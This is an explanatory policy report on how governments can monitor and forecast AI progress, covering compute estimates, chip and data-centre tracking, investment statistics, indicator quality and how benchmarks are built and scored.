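# Monitoring and Forecasting AI Progress for Policymakers: Indicators, Institutions and the Role of a Scientific Panel

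## What governments need to know about AI progress

Monitoring AI progress means regularly and consistently measuring what AI systems can do, what goes into building them and how people use them. Forecasting means estimating how those quantities will change. Governments do both in other fields. For example, statistical offices condense thousands of prices into one inflation rate, and finance ministries plan around forecasts of it. AI has no equivalent of the inflation rate, so officials piece together figures from research groups, universities, companies and international bodies, which use different methods and have different purposes.

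Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and do much else. A handful of companies build frontier models, and governments have to make decisions about these models where the right choice depends on a technical trend.

### Three decisions that depend on a trend

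If a law requires developers to notify the government when they train a model with more than a set amount of compute (computing power), the government needs to know when to revise that threshold. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold that only one or two developers cross today will soon catch many ordinary models. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of between two and six each year. At a threefold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about a tenth of that in two years, and a developer could then reach it without crossing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same fall takes 15 months at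 a sixfold rate and more than three years at a twofold rate.

That range is too wide to set a review date by, and even experts use it loosely. Bengio and colleagues link the top of their range to a saving of 10 to 100 times by 2030, but a sixfold annual rate would compound to about 1,300 times over four years. Twofold and threefold rates would give savings of 16 and 81 times, which are within the 10 to 100 they report.

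To budget for the staff and machines to test frontier models itself, a government needs to know how many models will appear and how long a test stays useful. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports 107 notable models for 2025, 59 of them from the United States and 35 from China, though only some of these were at the frontier. Much of the testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, which leaves little room to measure differences between strong models. Replacements cost more because testers are moving from question sets to working environments in which a model has to carry out a task, so last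 year's testing budget is a poor guide to next year's.

To prepare for a new cyber capability, governments need to know how much time they have. If hospitals and water companies need 18 months to replace a type of vulnerable software, the government needs to know the probability that attackers will have AI models able to exploit it within that time. Testing today's best model helps estimate this, but the government also needs to know how long a capability takes to spread from a leading developer to cheap models that anyone can download. That delay can be short because developers can train a model on the outputs of a more powerful one, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

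### From inputs to effects

Compute, data and algorithms are the main inputs to a frontier model. During pre-training, developers feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to a neural network, which is a large web of adjustable numerical connections. An algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. Developers can also let the finished model use more compute for each answer, so that it works through intermediate steps first. Much of the improvement in 2025 came from post-training and from this extra compute, so counting only pre-training compute leaves out both.

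When developers increase training compute tenfold, technical measures of performance tend to improve by a predictable amount. Bengio and colleagues report that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they stress that it is an observed pattern and may break down at larger scales. Particular skills can also improve suddenly, as when models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Better scores do not guarantee a better product, and OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the pattern.

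The United Nations panel describes a chain that runs from a technology to access, then to adoption by firms and public services, then to uneven spread across sectors and countries, and finally to economic outcomes. The delays along this chain vary widely. According to Bengio and colleagues, programmers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training. On employment, the panel cites both a relative fall of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data showing effects near zero. The comparison is loose because the American figure covers only young workers, but it is still a reason not to infer job losses directly from a capability trend.

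Tests before release cannot answer these questions. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that risks depend on how people use a system, and that connecting it to other tools can extend its abilities in ways nobody predicted. A government that cares about a system's effects therefore has to keep measuring them after release.

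A forecast gives a probability or a range for a future outcome, so that people can score it later. For example, experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave even odds that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The best published score on FrontierMath had reached 88% by the middle of 2026. One surprise is weak evidence about a group of forecasters, but officials can learn from it because the forecasts were numerical. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. It has no probability, so nobody can score it in the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has written four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled to accelerating progress.

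### The proposal that governments measure for themselves

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build this capacity internally. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They argued that governments learned about AI mainly by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. They expected that public staff who did the measuring would know what policymakers needed and could also advise other departments.

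Part of the proposal concerned systems already in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial face-analysis products performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such audits to run continuously because companies keep updating their products after an audit ends.

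They also wanted governments to follow research before it became a product. Officials could count papers by subfield, track benchmark scores and monitor inputs such as compute and dataset size, which may change before performance does. Some of the most useful signals would come from pairs of measures. If image-recognition systems improve quickly on a standard test but slowly on a version with pictures chosen to be difficult, their capability is improving faster than their robustness. A rapid increase in both papers and progress on AI for cyberattack could prompt a government to spend more on defence.

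Whittlestone and Clark listed six uses for the results of monitoring AI: checking whether products comply with regulation, ranking products publicly so that companies compete on qualities such as fairness, making impact assessments more rigorous, comparing countries' AI sectors, directing research funding, and giving early warning. Without a monitoring system, they expected three failures. First, companies would release harmful technology that governments had no tools to deal with. Second, the information gap between companies and the state would widen, and unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried, imprecise laws. Third, private funders would set up measurement schemes that served commercial interests.

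The prediction of a persistent information gap has held up well. Five years later, the United Nations panel found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. The evidence on commercial capture is more mixed, because a non-profit (Epoch AI) and a university (Stanford) run two of the main public trackers.

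The proposal's weak point was its reliance on openness. Whittlestone and Clark imagined officials working mostly from published research and products on sale to anyone, and they said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. In March 2023 OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4, then its leading model, but left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

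The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), written for a British audience, argued that governments should not depend on outside trackers alone. It found several gaps in the existing ones. Epoch AI had to infer training compute when developers did not publish it, and would miss unreleased models. Annual reports went out of date before the next edition. Some trackers depended on a few individuals or a small organisation that might stop the work. A database of AI incidents drew on news stories and user reports, so it overrepresented spectacular failures relative to small, common ones. Benchmarks mostly measured accuracy and were little help in assessing AI's effects on society.

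The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore went further than Whittlestone and Clark. It wanted governments to consider powers that no research group has: to require standard reports from developers, to obtain commercially sensitive information in confidence, and to make cloud companies share data on the compute they rent out. It suggested monitoring compute as an early pilot because compute is much easier to track than data or talent, but added that compute could become a worse guide to capability if training becomes more efficient or models more specialised. Some of the trackers in the survey have changed since 2023, but monitoring still depends on voluntary disclosure, and Bengio and colleagues find visibility especially poor for models that companies use only internally.

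### The evidence dilemma

Better measurement shortens the wait for evidence but does not end it. AI capabilities change within months, while studies of their effects need time to collect data and longer to interpret it. Bengio and colleagues call the result the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel puts more weight on the risk of acting too late, since the time to decide may have passed before the evidence exists. In a 1980 book cited by Whittlestone and Clark, David Collingridge described a similar problem for technology in general. People can steer a technology while it is young, but by the time they know its effects, it has become hard to steer.

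How much evidence a government needs before acting depends on how harmful it would be to act unnecessarily or to wait too long. Replacing vulnerable hospital software is useful even if the feared cyber capability arrives late, so a modest probability may justify starting. A reporting threshold set slightly too low creates some extra paperwork, and the government can raise it. Mistakenly banning a whole class of models would do far more harm, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence first.

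### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly, in the same way, to show how AI is changing. The answers to five questions determine whether an indicator should inform a policy decision.

1. Does it measure what matters? Compute often stands in for capability, and a benchmark score for useful work. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the distance between test results and performance in real settings. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that functioned, but people still had to put in significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.
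2. Is it current? The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 rests on evidence from before December 2025. Its team had already begun to publish shorter updates between editions because, as PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) put it, the field moves too quickly for a single annual report.
3. Is it comparable over time and between countries? A series breaks when its producer changes the tasks or the scoring. Results from one country may also fail to carry over to another: in one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.
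4. Is its producer independent? Developers have the best data on their own models and a stake in how the results look. If test questions find their way into the training data, a problem known as contamination, the score goes up without any gain in ability, and most developers neither track nor disclose this.
5. Would a change in it alter a decision? Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government might fund a measurement body with no link to the departments that decide, and advised starting with pilot projects that answer a specific policy need. Many governments have not reached that point. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, report that within the European Union only Finland, France and Hungary had set performance indicators for judging the results of their AI policies.

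A source that meets some of these tests may fail others. A university's yearly index can be independent and consistent but arrive too late for a decision about cyber defence. A developer's internal figures may be only days old and highly relevant, but outsiders can do little to check them.

### Who produces the evidence

| Producer | Kind of body | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Non-profit research group | Data on models' compute, training data, cost and benchmark scores |
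| METR | Non-profit evaluator | Time horizons: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that models can complete |
| Stanford's AI Index | University project | Yearly report on research, investment, policy and technical performance |
| OECD | Intergovernmental organisation | Policy observatory, incident database, scenarios for 2030 |
| Government testing institutes | Public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Tests of frontier models, some under voluntary agreements with developers |
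| Forecasting groups | Platforms and research institutes, such as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute | Probabilities and dates for future developments |
| Scientific panels | International groups of experts, including one at the United Nations | Periodic reviews of the published evidence |

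## Tracking computing power and investment

Compute is easier to track than data or talent because it comes from physical chips that somebody has to buy, house, power and cool. Most public figures on compute come from one organisation, Epoch AI, which maintains a database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950. Other trackers build on this database, including Stanford's AI Index, which uses it to count notable models. Two trackers that publish the same number may therefore be repeating a single estimate.

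A count of notable models is also a weak guide to who has the most capable ones. A model can qualify by setting a record, being cited often or gaining many users, so a small academic model counts as much as a frontier one. The United Nations panel's national totals for 2025 would be the same whether the Chinese models had used as much compute as the American ones or a hundredth as much. Estimates of training compute capture such differences in scale.

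### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method counts the arithmetic. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the adjustable connections in its network. For every token, training involves a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about twice as many, which makes six in total:

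*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The other method counts the hardware:

*training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

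Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to try both methods on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and a utilisation of 38–43%. Meta's model card, a short public description of the model, adds 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, equal to about 78 days of continuous work for 16,384 chips. The H100's peak speed in the number format Meta used is 989 trillion operations per second.

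- Counting the arithmetic: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Counting the hardware: (30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware result is 16% higher than Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About half of that difference probably comes from the factor of six, which leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a passage to one another. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training this model on one passage of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives. Interruptions may explain some of the rest, because the chip-hours may include time when the run was halted. Meta's paper lists more than 400 interruptions, most often caused by a faulty chip. An error of 16% is too small to matter for most policy purposes.

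### Why the estimates are getting weaker

The two methods agree this well because Meta disclosed every term. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation would have had to assume 30–50%, giving 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵, which is still a good estimate. The estimate gets much worse when the developer also withholds the number of chips, the length of the run and the number format, since an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The parameter count can also be misleading, because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula needs the number of parameters used per token, not the total.

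Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by their 90% intervals. A "confident" estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP has an interval from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is too wide to help judge whether a model crosses a legal compute threshold. Data on hardware utilisation are also scarce. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models when it analysed what drove the growth of training compute.

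When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models where both are known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would explain the model's scores. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a table, but using the estimates as evidence that compute drives scores would be circular, so Epoch AI advises excluding them from any study of that question.

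A second weakness is that outsiders can rarely estimate the computing used in reinforcement learning, and more disclosure about pre-training would not change that. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, not counting the computation used to update the model. If Meta's model had generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, that would have added 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of its pre-training. Developers rarely publish the number of attempts, and nobody can infer it from the size of the model or its training text.

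Final training runs are also only one use of a developer's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference, which means running finished models for users. Within research and development, most of the 2024 compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A government that tracks only the largest training runs therefore sees only a small part of how the leading developers use their chips.

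The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the usual fivefold annual growth (Epoch AI gives an interval of four to six), the largest run by the end of 2026 should be about ten times bigger. The lack of a larger known run means that either developers have shifted their spending to other kinds of training, or someone has done a larger run whose size outsiders cannot estimate. A regulator would want to know which, but the public figures do not show it.

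### Counting the world's AI chips

The total stock of AI chips is harder to hide than a single training run, because chip makers report their revenue to investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database adds up the output of the main designers and converts it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed with 8-bit numbers. For example, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

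Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database describes how researchers use Nvidia's revenue to estimate the number of its chips, which make up over 60% of the total. They take the quarterly revenue that Nvidia reports from AI computing, remove a few per cent for software and cloud services, split the rest between chip models using remarks from the company's earnings calls, and divide each part by an estimated price. In the year to January 2025 this revenue was $102.3 billion. If Nvidia had sold only H100-class chips that year, prices of $25,000 to $32,000 would imply sales of between 3.2 and 4.1 million chips. Nvidia actually sold a mixture of models, so the estimated split between them is a second source of error.

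Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the method. He disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It overestimated Hopper shipments by 8% and underestimated Blackwell shipments by 15%, so it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

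Estimates are harder to make for the other chipmakers. Google buys its TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom, so researchers start from Broadcom's AI revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' figures. They are least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips. For most intervals in the database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, a much narrower range than for a single undisclosed training run.

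The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The estimated rate depends heavily on the period chosen. An earlier Epoch AI figure, 3.3 times a year, starts in 2022 and so includes the surge. It also measures the total stock of chips rather than quarterly additions. Over two years, the higher rate implies about 75% more growth than the lower one.

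Peak speed is a poor measure of how many AI agents the chips can run. An agent works through a task in many steps and keeps a long record of what it has done. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and that record from memory, so the speed of the memory and of the links between chips often matters more than the speed of the arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that takes these factors into account. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for agentic inference, measured by this index, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure is more useful to a labour ministry or cyber-defence agency that wants to know how much work AI agents could do. However, the index is newer and less tested than the 8-bit measure, and it describes what the chips could do if their owners used all of them for agents.

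### Measuring data centres from outside

Sales figures show how many chips exist, and to find out where they are, researchers look for the data centres that house them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes a chain of inferences that starts with cooling equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that this equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

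1. Researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans.
2. A statistical model fitted to hundreds of cooling products converts those features into cooling capacity.
3. Dividing by an overhead factor gives the IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves.
4. Dividing the IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,450 with its share of the surrounding equipment, so 100 megawatts would supply some 69,000 of them.
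5. Multiplying by the peak speed of each chip gives the computing capacity of the site.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

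Permits help check estimates of a data centre's power capacity and can reveal a project before the foundations are laid. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and American developers normally need an air-quality permit for them. The application may list the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. However, plans can change after a permit is filed, and many jurisdictions outside the United States do not publish such documents.

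The fourth step depends partly on the estimates of chip sales and ownership. Researchers usually do not know which chips a building holds, so they use those estimates to infer it from what the owner bought in the previous quarter. If the sales figures are wrong, some of the data-centre figures will be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

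Epoch AI currently covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. These are the five largest by power:

| Data centre | Owner of the hardware | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
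| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because its chips do fewer operations per watt. The ranking also changes quickly. A slightly earlier version of Epoch AI's ranking had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second with 946 megawatts. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Grid operators need power figures, but anyone who uses them to estimate compute will underestimate its growth.

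The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (interval 30–79%). It misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to assess, since they can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The database doesn't always show who is using a site, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, often on secret terms. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents (interval 1.25–2.19 million) and Google DeepMind used 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million). These intervals overlap, so outsiders can't be sure which company used more.

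### The American and Chinese shares

According to a widely quoted statistic from Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15%. The underlying dataset, introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), contains about 500 clusters, which are large groups of AI chips on one site. Researchers found them in news reports, company announcements, research papers and existing lists, and included each cluster that had at least 1% of the computing power of the largest one known when it started up. People often call these clusters the 500 largest, but the dataset leaves out any that the researchers could not find.

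Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of the computing power in GPU clusters in early 2025. Coverage was 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud business, under 4% for Google's TPU chips and about 2% for the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Epoch AI nevertheless considered the overall distribution broadly representative. Coverage of Chinese computing power, measured against an outside estimate of China's total, was also 10–20%, which gives some support to that view.

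China's true share could still vary widely within that range. If the dataset caught 10% of China's computing power and 20% of everybody else's, China's true share would be 26%. With the coverage rates reversed, it would be 8%. When staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data, they treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

Outsiders cannot check the Chinese entries either, because Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It began doing this after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Publishing a measurement can therefore make the next one harder, a problem economic statisticians seldom face.

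Epoch AI has since retired the cluster dataset and moved to customs records and data on domestic chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on these sources, reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Two different methods now put the American share near three-quarters, so that part of the old statistic looks sound. The Chinese share is less certain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records for 2024 and 2025 hint at smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China.

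Developers can also use chips located in other countries. A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude such arrangements. The national shares are good evidence of where a government could inspect or tax AI hardware, but much weaker evidence of which country's developers can train the next frontier model. That evidence is weaker still for smaller countries, whose companies and universities may do all their work on machines elsewhere.

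### Why the investment totals cannot be added

Headlines about AI investment draw on several data series that measure the same money at different points. The narrowest covers venture capital, which specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. The OECD tracks it with deal records from Preqin, a commercial data firm. Stanford's AI Index reports private investment, which covers funding rounds in privately held AI companies. Its wider total for corporate investment adds mergers, minority stakes and share offerings. Other series track capital spending by the big cloud companies and the revenue of chip makers, above all Nvidia.

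Suppose an investor puts one dollar into an AI company, which spends it on renting compute, and the cloud provider reinvests all of it in a new data centre. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, including $26 billion for servers and networking. About 68 cents of the investor's dollar would therefore go to the makers of computing equipment.

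| Step | Where the dollar appears | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays the AI company | Venture capital or private investment | $1.00 |
| AI company pays the cloud provider | AI company's compute costs and cloud provider's revenue | $1.00 |
| Cloud provider builds a data centre | Capital spending | $1.00 |
| Part of that pays for servers and networking | Revenue of Nvidia and other suppliers | $0.68 |

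Adding the column would give $3.68 of AI investment from a single dollar of new money. Actual flows are more complicated. Cloud providers build data centres before they receive rent for them, using their own profits and loans, so their capital spending in a given year can be far larger than everything AI companies raised. Some of that spending also goes to data centres for their ordinary business. The totals differ mainly for these reasons, and each is valid as long as it is not treated as the size of "AI investment" in general.

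Private investment figures can distort comparisons between countries. The 2025 AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, a ratio of twelve to one, while the cluster data imply a ratio of five to one in computing power. The investment figures exclude what companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own profits, along with most state funding, so they understate AI spending in a country where large companies and the government pay for more of the work.

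A chip maker or cloud provider sometimes invests in an AI company, which then spends the money on the investor's own products. Amazon, for example, owns a large stake in Anthropic and also owns the New Carlisle data centre that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's cloud division runs mostly on chips that Nvidia has sold to others and rents back. Such deals can make commercial sense for both sides, but they are awkward for statisticians because they raise both sales and investment without any outside customer paying for anything.

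Individual companies' spending is a clearer indicator than the totals. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Among suppliers, the news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion between August and October 2026, about 93% of it from data centres. Nvidia's data-centre sales for the whole year to January 2025 were $115.3 billion.

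### Borrowing and the wider economy

For several years the cloud companies could pay for construction from what they earned, but that is ending. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in, during the third quarter of the year. To increase spending beyond that point, the companies will need to draw on cash reserves, issue new shares or borrow.

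Reuters reported in late November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The story covered the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, which described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that stress in one place could spread. If AI companies earn less than they expect and rent less compute, the cloud provider loses revenue but still has to repay its bonds, while the chip maker loses orders and its stake in the AI company loses value. Circular deals concentrate these losses on the same few firms, and complex deals make it hard for a lender to tell how much of the risk it holds. The Bank also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls.

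Epoch AI is less worried about the near term. From a study of Anthropic's expansion in August 2026, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. These views are compatible, because lenders may keep funding the expansion for another two years and still lose heavily afterwards. A central bank has to prepare for those losses however likely they are. Heavy borrowing also means that the supply of compute now depends on credit markets, which can turn faster than a data centre can be built. Forecasts of AI progress that smoothly extrapolate chip sales don't account for this.

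Investment in AI infrastructure has raised American GDP by less than the amount spent. Investment in data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because most of the money buys imported equipment. GDP measures production within a country, so when an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import. Furman's total rises to about 0.6% when he includes the stock-market boom that accompanied the construction, because people who feel richer spend more.

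A finance ministry can use Furman's estimate to judge how much of recent growth would disappear if construction stopped. The estimate does not measure the economic value of AI, because it covers spending on buildings and chips, not what anyone produces with them. Furman found the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

### From capacity to capability

Input data are most useful for questions about capacity and concentration. Five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and the market is concentrated even if these estimates are off by a wide margin. Input data can also be used to estimate rough limits on growth over the next two or three years, since a data centre that will open in 2028 should already have a site, a permit or an order for equipment. Epoch AI used this kind of evidence to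 estimate that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips.

This kind of data largely misses algorithmic progress. Researchers estimate it by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much less compute later models needed to reach it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute required for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the required compute fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, which is close to the twofold to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report*. The interval is wide because developers change model design, training data and compute at the same time, and analysts have to separate the effects statistically.

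Combining the two trends compounds the uncertainty. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve two- to sixfold, a frontier run in two years will have 100 to 900 times the effective compute of one today. The width of that range comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which satellite imagery cannot measure. A shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress, by an amount that is hard to estimate, because some improvements can only be tested in large experiments. Estimates of price declines for users vary widely too. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen.

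A developer can use compute to predict its next model's performance if it holds the data and training method constant while changing the scale. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of much smaller models, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. It used these and the older Llama 2 models to estimate how compute related to the probability the model gave to correct answers, and how that probability related to the final score. Its forecast for one benchmark of school science questions extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and was only slightly too low. An outsider who knows the compute of a developer's next model only to within a factor of 10, and nothing about its data or training method, cannot make the same kind of forecast. Even Meta's forecast was for a single benchmark score, which is not enough to establish what people would be able to do with the model.

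## Benchmarks and combined capability indices

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Developers publish these scores with almost every new model, which makes them the most widely quoted evidence of what AI can do. Each score depends on who wrote the tasks, how testers ran the model and how they marked its answers. These choices can affect a score more than the difference between two competing models does.

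### How a benchmark is built, run and scored

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on mathematics, science and the humanities, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety collected from more than 1,000 contributors. Each question has one clear answer that nobody can quickly find online. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, reports in its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* that people with PhDs answer 65% of the GPQA questions correctly, while skilled non-experts answer only 34% correctly, even with access to the web.

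Testers then have to decide what the model may do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* sets out the rules for FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that would take a specialist hours or days. The model may reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens, but after 660,000 it has to answer in its next message. It submits its answer as a short program. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing.

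A computer can check a FrontierMath answer exactly. For Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis uses a second language model to decide whether each answer matches the reference answer, so grading errors can also affect the score.

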